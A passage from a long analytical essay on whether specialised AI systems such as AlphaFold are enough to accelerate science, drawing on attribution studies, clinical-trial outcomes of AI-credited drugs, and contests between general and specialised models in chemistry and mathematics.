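Predicting the climate of 2080 is much harder, even though the physics is the same. Nobody has data from a world that warm, and nobody will be able to check the forecast for more than fifty years. Channing and Ghosh list predicting a future climate from the present one among the cases where current methods fail. They also describe a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets, although the forces it had learned were little like Newton's. Such a model may be reliable only in conditions like those it trained on.

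Specialised systems can solve some problems in genomics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changing a single letter of human DNA affects gene regulation. Its AlphaMissense predicts whether replacing one amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease, using AlphaFold's structures and evidence of how far evolution has preserved that part of the protein. Kohli, whose division built both, says that AlphaMissense outperforms other computational methods on standard datasets.

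Specialised systems are less suited to predicting which patients will fall ill or respond to a drug. According to Channing and Ghosh, a typical cancer genomics study might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients. Even if none of those genes were related to the outcome, a conventional statistical test would flag about 500 by chance. Studying more patients, rather than using a larger model, would remove this problem.

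Predicting drug toxicity suits a specialised system poorly on every criterion. A drug can damage the liver, disturb the heart's rhythm or harm one patient in ten thousand, and each of these requires a separate prediction. Much of the evidence about failed drugs is in company files. Researchers can train a model on tests of cells in a dish, but a model that predicts those results well might not predict harm in people.

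Even so, a mediocre toxicity model could be valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs are toxic, and that a model catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. A company that dropped every flagged candidate would have 740 left, 20 of them toxic. The share of toxic drugs entering trials would fall from 10% to under 3%, but the company would also lose 180 safe candidates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily chemists can replace them. The checklist is therefore a guide to which problems a specialised system can solve, and may understate how much one can help with the others.

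Simulating a whole cell fails the checklist for a more basic reason: biologists have not settled what to measure. Many current "virtual cell" models learn from gene activity in single cells. Channing and Ghosh point out that these models often omit the forces on a cell and its position in the body, though relevant processes range in size from single atoms to millimetres. Biohub (2026), the research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, launched a programme to collect better data, saying that an accurate model would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exist.

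In materials science, predicting which materials are stable is a problem that suits a specialised system, but finding which are useful is not. The laws that govern how atoms bond are well understood but take a lot of computing to simulate. Google DeepMind trained a system called GNoME to approximate them, using about 48,000 known stable materials. It proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. By Channing and Ghosh's count, outside researchers had made 736 of the proposed materials, equivalent to about one in 500 of those predicted to be stable. Laboratories have tried to make only a few, so the low proportion does not mean that the rest are wrong. But Kohli counted predicted materials as equivalent to known ones in estimating that GNoME delivered 800 years of scientific progress in a day. Besides whether a material is stable, a battery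 manufacturer needs to know how to make it, what it costs and whether it survives a thousand charges.

Specialised systems are still succeeding where the conditions are good. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf) reported on ESMFold2, an open-source tool that has predicted the shapes of about a billion proteins, five times as many as AlphaFold's database contains. By August, Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph) explains that the system had largely done what it was built to do, and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. ESMFold2 works on the same problem as AlphaFold, so it hardly counts as a separate test of what specialised systems can solve.

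### How many important problems pass?

Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks that very few of his industry's problems have been solved this way, but he wants to solve the rest in the same way. AI can predict a protein's structure well, he said in a podcast interview, but that is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kind of problems in drug discovery. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, reports that Ricks still expects the future to lie in building "more and more models of those narrow prediction problems". His reason is that biology does not follow the same rules throughout, as human language does. He also thinks large language models are not particularly good at biology and chemistry, having learned from human language. (Direct contests between general and specialised systems, which come later, are a better guide to that than his impression from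 early 2026.)

Ricks's fraction is a figure of speech, and it gives every problem equal weight, though predicting toxicity in people might be worth a hundred lesser problems. His position is still coherent, and close to Aguirre's. It implies that drug discovery needs roughly a thousand systems like AlphaFold, each for a different problem, so its plausibility depends on how many of those problems have suitable data or could have it collected at a tolerable cost.

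Schmidt and Mahesh name weather forecasting, much of genomics and "very limited areas of chemistry" as fields that meet the conditions, and expect others to take decades. Their reasons include both cost and the difficulty of repeating results. Protein crystallography, the main method behind the Protein Data Bank, gives unusually repeatable results, but in most experimental science results vary because cell lines change over time, chemicals contain traces of other substances and the humidity in the laboratory shifts. A model trained on such measurements may learn the quirks of each laboratory instead of the biology.

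Schmidt and Mahesh propose using agents built on large language models instead. Like biologists working with imperfect evidence, such an agent could run several calculations and a few laboratory tests, and decide how far to trust each. This is a reasonable description of research, but bad data favours agents less than Schmidt and Mahesh suggest, because an agent that orders a test in a laboratory with drifting cell lines also gets a misleading answer. Zitnik lists sparse, delayed and noisy feedback among the things AI scientists can't yet handle. If few fields have good data, that counts against narrow sufficiency, but it may favour the bottleneck view as much as the view that general AI is needed.

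Dividing research into stages gives a more detailed picture than sorting whole fields. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, distinguish four: choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They think AI has so far shown the most potential in design, where AlphaFold belongs, and that its help in choosing questions is subtler. In their model, new knowledge appears at the rate

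Ȧ = ω × A × S, where ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here *A* is the stock of existing knowledge, *S* is the number of scientists, and ω is their productivity. The letters α, β, γ and δ measure productivity in questions, ideas, design and testing, in that order.

The model multiplies the stages together, so a tenfold improvement in design alone makes science ten times as productive. This is right if better design makes the same number of tests yield ten times as many successes. But if AI only makes design ten times faster, and each stage used to take a quarter of a project's time, the project now takes 77.5% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. An observer measuring how much a specialised tool has helped should therefore look at both the success rate of experiments and the time scientists save.

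Agrawal and colleagues treat human judgement as indispensable, especially where data are scarce. They assume this for roughly the next ten years rather than deriving it, and they do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgement, so it is weaker support for Aguirre than it may seem. Their model is more useful for identifying where the disagreement lies. Most specialised successes so far have come in design, and the case for general AI is strongest if choosing questions and generating ideas are the main limits on progress in a field.

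Researchers can also extend a narrow system to neighbouring problems. AlphaFold 3 covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and AlphaMissense reuses AlphaFold's predictions for a different purpose. Ricks's thousand problems may therefore need far fewer than a thousand separate projects. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) interprets AlphaFold's development as part of a transition from narrow systems towards more universal ones, but this seems overstated, since every version predicts molecular structures.

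### Could people build the missing datasets?

A supporter of narrow AI can reply to Schmidt and Mahesh that nobody designed the Protein Data Bank for AI. It grew slowly because thousands of laboratories chose proteins one at a time, for their own reasons. A project designed to train a model could choose the most informative experiments and reduce variation between laboratories by using the same protocol everywhere.

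Biohub is the largest test of this reply. It launched its Virtual Biology Initiative in April 2026, and in October it announced that the total commitment had reached $1.8 billion. The money is meant to pay for data on how cells respond to change, so that AI models can predict what an intervention will do. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) gives each partner's share:

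| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Money pledged in April |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million | Measurement, modelling and computing over five years |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | More than $500 million | Past federal spending on datasets it will now contribute |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New investment |

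The NIH's share is the cost of data that already exist, so about $1.3 billion is for future work. That is around 6% of the estimated cost of the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, even though this problem looks harder. The comparison is rough, because modern instruments can measure thousands of cells at once, whereas structural biologists worked on one protein at a time. Much of the money will also pay for inventing instruments, which suggests that nobody can yet collect all the necessary data at any price.

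Reusing old data also takes work. Channing and Ghosh describe an attempt to harmonise nine files from a public archive of cancer images. It took 329.5 hours over six months and yielded only 41 data fields that three or more of the files shared. Biohub plans to standardise the NIH's collections for AI training, which could involve a lot of this work.

The cost of Ricks's programme depends on which example is typical. If each of a thousand problems needed its own $1.3 billion dataset, the total would be $1.3 trillion. The Department of Energy has separately announced 278 awards that share up to $5 billion, as Mark Skinner reported for the State Science and Technology Institute. That averages at most $18 million each, and a thousand projects of that size would cost $18 billion, which governments and drug companies could afford. Both totals are illustrations, since many problems could share data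 and some would need more. Nobody has published a list of the thousand problems or an estimate of what each would cost.

Someone also has to choose which datasets to build. The Department of Energy's awards address 26 challenges that the US government set in February 2026. According to the trade publication GovConWire, the US National Science Foundation has committed up to $100 million for datasets suited to AI, compared with $380 million for a network of 20 automated laboratories. At Google DeepMind, Kohli looks for "root node" problems that scientists agree traditional methods will not solve within a decade. No comparable process covers diseases that are neither national priorities nor commercially attractive.

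The commercial funders of Biohub's data will have exclusive access to it for a year before the public does. Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push*, quotes the institute's head of science, Alex Rives, as saying that commercial players need "some incentive" to take part. The arrangement may be worthwhile if the data would not otherwise exist. But it would make a fair blind test harder, because some competitors would have had the data for a year longer. To run one, the organisers would need to withhold some results from everyone, including the funders.

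NIH (2026) describes the planned cell models as "Super Intelligence (SI)", a name that can confuse the dispute because the models are narrow. If one of them leads to a treatment, the result should count as evidence for specialised AI.

### Results that would move each side

If a specialised system solved a problem that fails the checklist, that would be strong evidence that narrow AI is sufficient. Suppose that drug companies gave the developers of a toxicity model the structures of 500 drug candidates about to enter trials. The developers would submit sealed predictions of which ones would harm the liver, and toxicologists using the standard laboratory tests would do the same. If the model did much better than the toxicologists, despite its patchy training data, Schmidt and Mahesh would have less reason to think that such problems need agents. Many companies would have to take part, because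 perhaps only a few dozen of the 500 drugs would turn out to be harmful.

Before the attempt, someone should record how the problem scores on the checklist. Otherwise people who expected a failure could say afterwards that the problem had been easy. The record also needs a date, because a problem that fails the checklist for lack of data in 2026 could pass in 2031. Success after a large data-collection effort would be less surprising than success without the data, but it would do more to justify Ricks's plan, because funders could repeat the effort.

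Repeated failure by specialised models trained on good data would be evidence against narrow sufficiency. If Biohub and its partners collect the data they plan to, and specialised models still cannot predict how unfamiliar cell types respond to drugs by 2034, it will be harder to blame a shortage of data. A single failure could still mean that the project measured the wrong things. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the probability of such a failure is 0.3 if narrow AI is enough, and 0.6 on both the general-necessity and bottleneck views. Starting from equal confidence in all three views, failures in three separate fields would reduce confidence in narrow sufficiency from 33% to about 6% and raise confidence in each of the other two to about 47%.

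When specialised models fail on a problem, the data may be inadequate, or the problem may need a system with more breadth or autonomy. Finding out which is true would require giving a general system the same data, experimental budget and blind test. If it succeeded, the data were adequate and breadth or autonomy made the difference. If it also failed, the more likely explanations would be that the measurements had missed something important, or that the system tested was still well short of general AI.

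## What have attribution studies shown about AI's effect on science?

AlphaFold is the clearest success among specialised systems, so its effect on later research is the best available evidence of what such systems can deliver. The CASP contest measured how accurately AlphaFold predicts protein structures. To find out how much extra science it caused, researchers need an attribution study, which estimates how much of an outcome is due to a given tool.

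### How researchers estimate what a tool caused

Researchers choose an outcome, such as papers, patents or new drugs, and track it from before a tool arrives until some years after. They compare a treated group, which had the tool, with a comparison group, which did not. For example, if laboratories with AlphaFold went from 10 papers a year to 14, while similar laboratories without it went from 8 to 10, the estimated effect would be the first group's gain of four minus the second group's gain of two, or two papers a year. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the tool.

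Comparing scientists who use an AI tool with those who don't can mislead when scientists choose for themselves whether to adopt it. Highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, according to research that the economists Hill and Stein cite in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). A productive laboratory might have grown anyway, but a simple comparison would attribute that growth to AlphaFold. Researchers can match each adopter with a non-adopter who has a similar record, but they can't match people on ambition or promising unpublished ideas.

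Assigning the tool at random would solve this problem. According to Piper's *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* (2026), Aidan Toner-Rodgers claimed in a 2024 paper, which MIT later disowned, that a large American firm had randomised the rollout of an AI tool in its research laboratory. He also claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that it automated 57% of the work of generating ideas. Piper calls the paper a fraud.

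Many people had relied on one study of one company, based on data that outsiders could not examine. The main studies of AlphaFold lack random assignment, but they use public databases of papers, patents and proteins, and several teams have studied the same question.

### What happened to scientists who adopted AlphaFold

The broadest of these studies comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that advises governments on innovation policy. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) collected papers, patents, protein structures and clinical articles from 2018 to early 2025. They counted scientists as adopters from their first citation of AlphaFold 2. They matched adopters with other structural biologists by location, field, and earlier publications and citations, and compared how each group's output changed from quarter to quarter.

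They also followed scientists who cited other leading advances in structural biology from the same period. Some of these advances used AI, some predicted protein structures without it, and the rest were other new techniques. People who take up any new method early may be unusually ambitious, so this comparison gives a better idea of what was special about AlphaFold.

| Outcome | Researchers who adopted AlphaFold | Laboratories that adopted it | Compared with other leading advances |
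|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental protein structures | 45–49% more | Similar increase | Larger on almost every measure |
| Papers published | 2.5% more | 5.1% more | Mostly similar |
| Citations from other papers | 8.1% more | 10.4% more | Larger, but within the margin of error |
| Chance of disease-related research | 9.3% higher | 5.0% higher | Larger for researchers, mostly similar for laboratories |
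| Citations in clinical articles | No clear change | No clear change | Only non-AI protein prediction showed a gain |
| Citations in patents | 22.6% more | 34.2% more | Mostly similar for researchers, larger for laboratories |

The strongest result concerns the work closest to AlphaFold's own task. Researchers who adopted AlphaFold submitted many more experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, and these were less similar to known structures. The effects on applied research were moderate and mixed. Patents cited adopters' work more often, but they also more often cited work by researchers who had adopted other new methods, including methods without AI.

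Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, yet researchers who adopted AlphaFold received no more clinical citations than before. The difference may arise because scientists used AlphaFold mainly on projects that were already closer to medicine, or because clinical citations are so rare that the study could not detect a modest gain for each person. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that the adopters they identified may mostly do basic research, while other people apply it.

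Google DeepMind (2025) reported the doubling for papers and compared AlphaFold with "typical works in structural biology" rather than with other leading advances. That comparison is accurate, but it makes AlphaFold look more exceptional than the full results do.

Even the positive results may overstate AlphaFold's effect. After matching, the laboratories that adopted it still had more structures and patents than the others. Laboratories can also cite a tool without using it, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that their method probably exaggerates how heavily adopters relied on AlphaFold. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

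In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) later offered two reasons why applied research had not benefited more. The first is that five years may be too short for applications to appear. The data actually end less than four years after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021. If lack of time is the main reason, the weak results are compatible with narrow AI being enough, and the clinical figures should rise over the next few years.

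The other reason is that AlphaFold handles only a small part of the work that leads to a new drug. This counts against the idea that one tool can transform medicine, but not against Dave Ricks's plan to build many such tools. Someone who thinks general AI is necessary could reply that a general system would handle the remaining steps without a separate project for each. Richardson hopes for something in between, with more flexible tools that perform several related tasks and software that connects AI models to the rest of the laboratory, including its robots.

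### Comparing proteins instead of scientists

Hill and Stein avoided much of the self-selection problem by comparing proteins. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions, about 8% of the proteins in a large curated database already had an experimental structure. Predictions added little new information about these proteins, so Hill and Stein used them as the comparison group. The other 92%, the treated group, gained a predicted structure almost overnight, without scientists choosing which proteins received one.

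The economists followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted the papers about each one, excluding those that mainly reported a structure. Research on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. Before AlphaFold's release, research on the two groups had followed similar trends. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that an unrelated event in 2021 caused the change.

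These percentages compare changes in research on two groups of proteins, so they don't measure how much the total grew. By Hill and Stein's figures, each solved protein had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, so the two groups had very roughly equal shares of the research. If scientists had moved a tenth of their work on solved proteins to unsolved ones, the relative increase would have been about 22% without any additional papers. If they moved none, AlphaFold increased this kind of research by about a tenth overall. Either result could be valuable, but both are far smaller than the accelerations that Hassabis and Amodei describe.

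Sun, Choi and Yin tracked 245,396 experimental structures and also concluded that AlphaFold had turned the field's attention towards more novel proteins. This suggests that, at least within protein science, AlphaFold did the opposite of what people commonly worry AI will do, which is make scientists crowd into subjects where data are already plentiful.

The two main studies are harder to reconcile on experimental structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that adopters submitted 45 to 49% more structures, but Hill and Stein found almost no change in how many the whole field submitted. If adopters had previously submitted 40% of all structures, for example, a 45% increase in their submissions should have raised the total by 18%.

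Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect selection. Scientists often cite AlphaFold in the same paper that reports a new structure, so a first citation may just mark the start of a productive period. Alternatively, adopters may have gained while others lost, perhaps because both groups compete for time on the same expensive X-ray equipment. In either case, the total is a better guide to what AlphaFold did for science.

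AlphaFold did change how people do these experiments. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work backwards from a pattern of scattered X-rays to the structure that produced it, and a similar known structure is a useful starting point. Before AlphaFold, researchers were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this approach for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By the end of the study, the gap was under 10 points.

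Experiments continue partly because AlphaFold makes mistakes. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids it placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a chemist may need the protein's shape when a drug is attached.

### Why more basic research has not yet meant more drug research

Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on drug discovery. They used a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules, the raw material of most pills, affect a given protein. They found no increase in such tests on the previously unsolved proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their results private, so Hill and Stein could have missed a real increase.

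Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for medicine, since by one estimate as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure isn't enough to start a drug programme. Researchers also have to establish what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. That work may be coming, as research linking proteins with newly predicted structures to disease increased sharply in 2024.

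This is modest evidence against the hope that AlphaFold had removed the main obstacle to new drugs, but, like other missing benefits, it does little to decide between the three views. If biologists just need more time, the number of tests of molecules against these proteins should start to rise soon. A time lag will be a weak explanation if that number is still flat in 2030, with six more years of data.

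### How drugs credited to AI have done in trials

Drug trials provide a more direct measure of benefit. An early analysis published by the Boston Consulting Group in 2024, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found a success rate of 80 to 90% in Phase I, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe. That is well above the historical average. The rate in Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, was about 40%, close to the historical average. ProMarket puts the number of molecules at about two dozen.

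More recent figures show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes an analysis of small drug companies whose use of AI the institute had verified. Their Phase I success rate over three years was 75%, substantially higher than that of similar companies without AI, but their Phase II rate was about the same. Too few drugs had finished Phase III to analyse. Success rates across the industry had not changed, and development was taking longer.

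How much AI appears to improve success rates depends heavily on the average used for comparison. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook also found a Phase II success rate of 40%, but counted it as an improvement because it used an industry average of 29%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that about 70% of all drugs pass Phase I, so a Phase I success rate of 75% would barely be an improvement. Roland's comparison with similar companies over the same years is more trustworthy than these historical averages.

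PitchBook's sample was also small, with only 10 completed trials. The probability of four successes in ten is about 20% if the true success rate is 30%, and about 21% if it is 50%, so the result doesn't help determine whether AI made any difference in Phase II.

If the pattern holds, specialised AI designs better molecules but doesn't yet make better choices about which biological process to change. That would fit with AlphaFold's strong effect on structures and weak effect on drug research. But a simpler explanation is that AI usually had no role in choosing the target. According to Roland, most of the companies used it to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew.

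No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Three candidates have reached Phase III or beyond in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which its editors last checked in November:

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | Machine learning, with physics simulations, helped to assess over 13,000 compounds for a known target | Phase III complete; FDA decision due in March 2027 |
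| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule | Phase III began in September 2026; results expected in late 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts | Two Phase III trials; results expected from late 2028 |

Zasocitinib has the best results so far. In two Phase III trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. In a comparison with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). That is a real improvement for patients, but deucravacitinib has been on sale since 2022, so zasocitinib would not be a new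 class of treatment (pharmaphorum 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

Rentosertib would be more important evidence if it worked. One of the lead investigators of its Phase IIa trial says that nobody had previously linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis. In that trial, which Insilico's team published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided between the placebo and different doses, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. The Phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year.

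Any count of successes has to be set against the failures. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, a company known for simulating molecules, stopped developing the drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

### What people mean by "AI-discovered"

A company can call a drug AI-discovered if AI chose the target, designed the molecule, improved a molecule that chemists had already found, or picked the patients to treat. These contributions differ greatly in importance, and no rule sets how large one has to be. Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, rejects the label of first approved AI drug. He told the trade publication PharmaVoice that it is "not the term I would use" for a compound Nimbus identified in 2020.

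The date of AI's first approved drug could shift by years depending on whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. If it does and the FDA approves it, the first approval will come in early 2027. If it doesn't, the first approval will probably have to wait for the results of the other two drugs, near the end of the decade. IntuitionLabs calls rentosertib the furthest-advanced case, even though zasocitinib is already with the regulators.

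Companies have reasons to apply the label too broadly when investors like AI and to drop it when a drug fails. The institute behind Roland's figures tried to limit this by verifying AI's role in each programme, which gave it a smaller but better sample. To help settle whether general AI is needed, a record would also have to state which step AI performed, whether the system was specialised or general-purpose, and when the company chose the molecule.

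### A test using drugs chosen before 2023

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 offers a way to separate the effects of specialised and general AI. Drug candidates that companies had chosen by then owe little or nothing to general-purpose models, so their results over the coming years will show what specialised AI can do without such models. Zasocitinib belongs to this group, and rentosertib almost certainly does, since it had to complete earlier trials before its 2025 results.

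Later drug candidates can't provide the same test. Most laboratories now use general-purpose models for tasks such as reading papers, writing code or suggesting targets, and few record how much the models helped. If drugs chosen in 2025 do better than those chosen in 2021, general-purpose models might be the reason, but specialised systems also improved in those four years.

The earlier group can also be affected by general AI, because companies can use a chatbot to recruit patients or write documents for a drug they chose in 2021. This could shorten a trial, but it is unlikely to make an ineffective molecule work. The test should therefore compare success rates rather than speed, ideally in Phase II, because AI has yet to show an advantage there.

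Each drug in the group needs a counterpart that a similar company chose in the same years without AI, for a similar disease and an equally familiar target. The required number of drugs depends on how large an improvement we want to detect. These calculations assume that 30% of drugs without AI succeed in Phase II, and they give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

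| True success rate with AI | AI drugs needed if the 30% average is certain | Drugs needed in each group if we also have to measure the average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 170 | About 360 |
| 50% | About 45 | About 95 |
| 60% | About 20 | About 40 |

The 2024 analysis included only about two dozen molecules, so the group of drugs chosen before 2023 may never be large enough to detect a rise in the Phase II success rate from 30 to 40%, though it might reveal a rise to 50 or 60%. Suppose 60 of these drugs finish Phase II. If 30 succeed, that result is nearly 200 times more likely with a true rate of 50% than with a true rate of 30%. If 24 succeed, the two rates explain the result almost equally well, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

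A success rate of 50%, against 30% for the matched drugs, would be strong evidence that specialised AI helps to find treatments that work. The evidence would be even stronger if the advantage held for drugs with new targets, because people most often say that broader intelligence is necessary for choosing targets. At a 50% success rate, the same number of Phase II trials would yield about two-thirds more promising drugs. That increase would support Aguirre's claim that tools have a lot to offer, but it would be far less than the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects from powerful AI.

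If the drugs did no better than their counterparts, we should be less confident that narrow AI is sufficient, but the result wouldn't show that general AI is any better. To test that, a company could let a general-purpose model help select the targets for a random half of its diseases, and use only specialised tools for the rest. A higher Phase II success rate with the general-purpose model would favour the view that breadth matters. If the two rates were equal, and no better than the rate for drugs found without AI, that would favour the bottleneck view.

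Researchers could draw up the list of pre-2023 drugs now, while most of the results are still unknown. It should include candidates that companies have already abandoned and give the reason for each, so that readers can distinguish drugs that failed to help patients from drugs whose makers ran out of money.

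## When general and specialised systems attack the same problem, which does better?

If specialised systems are enough for science, they should at least outperform general ones at their own tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues expect them to keep doing so as AI improves. Chess fits this expectation well, since programmers can now easily write chess-only software that beats Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. In mathematics, specialised systems produced several of AI's best results until 2024, but general-purpose models have since solved some of the field's most famous problems. Direct comparisons in laboratory science are harder to interpret.

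### A benchmark for reading experiments

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The team, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, took the questions from published papers and experts' own experiments. The questions come with images such as spectra, microscope pictures and X-ray diffraction patterns. A model has to work out what the evidence supports without going beyond it, and gets no partial credit.

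The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best specialised one scored 29.0%.

The four "specialised" models in this comparison are large language models with extra scientific training. They answer questions about many fields, so they are really general-purpose models. AlphaFold could not have been included, because it predicts molecular structures and cannot answer a question about a spectrum. The result therefore has no bearing on whether a general model could replace a system like AlphaFold.

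It is also weak evidence about scientific training. All four specialised models belong to the Intern family, so the comparison partly measures one developer against many others. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in the models' size and training. Comparing a single model before and after its scientific training would isolate that effect.

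The benchmark is more informative about the general models. Across all 28 models, accuracy was 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that crossed disciplines. The second figure is lower than one might expect if breadth is the general models' great advantage. But cross-disciplinary questions may be harder for anyone, so the gap does not show that a specialist would do better on them.

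The researchers also removed the images and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points, but the models flagged the missing evidence in only 9.2% of cases. The researchers had instructed the models to answer, and the text sometimes contained clues, but it would still be unacceptable for a scientist to interpret a microscope picture without having seen it.

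In the typical model, misreading the image caused about a third of the errors, and relying on familiar patterns instead of the image caused another fifth. A specialised program that measured the peaks in a spectrum might prevent many of the misreadings, which suggests that general models are weak partly because they lack good specialised tools.

### Contests with true specialists

A better comparison tests a general-purpose model against a program built for the same prediction. Kevin Jablonka and colleagues made several such comparisons in *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (2024). They gave GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, extra training on chemical examples written as ordinary questions and answers. It often matched or beat conventional machine-learning models, especially when examples were scarce. For one property of metal alloys, GPT-3 trained on about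 50 examples matched a specialised model trained on more than 1,000.

GPT-3 is now very old, but the pattern still matters because specialised systems do best where data are plentiful, and most scientific problems lack good data. A general model that needs a twentieth of the examples could make many of Dave Ricks's thousand prediction problems affordable to solve. However, Jablonka's team retrained the model for each task, which produced a set of narrow predictors. General training may be a cheap way to make specialised tools, which supports the general-necessity view on cost but doesn't show that an AI system has to run the research.

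Predicting protein structures would be a harder test, because AlphaFold had so much data. But a general model doesn't need to compete with AlphaFold, since it can run AlphaFold and use the output. A more interesting test would be whether a general agent could build a comparable system for a new problem. This test could be modelled on CASP, the blind test of structure prediction. Organisers could give human specialists and a general agent the same data, computing budget and deadline, then score the predictions from both systems against unreleased experimental results. If the agent's system won repeatedly, running a separate specialist project for each problem would look inefficient. If the human specialists won, Goldfeder and colleagues would have much better evidence for their position than chess provides.

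### How general models overtook specialised ones in mathematics

Mathematics has a longer record of both kinds of system working on similar problems. In 2022, DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a specialised system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game and found a method that needs 47, though this method works only in a kind of arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

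Two more DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, people first had to translate every problem into formal mathematical language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved one problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof solved three others in three days altogether. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked in ordinary language and each solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limit.

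Both 2024 systems combined a language model with other components, so they were not purely narrow. But people still had to do the translation, until a model that could read made that step unnecessary. By August 2026, general models could also translate in the other direction. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents spend eleven days writing out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents completed a very large translation rather than making a discovery.

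General models also began to make discoveries, and they improved quickly. In June 2026, the best model solved six of ten problems in a test called First Proof but still trailed top mathematicians (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

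In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

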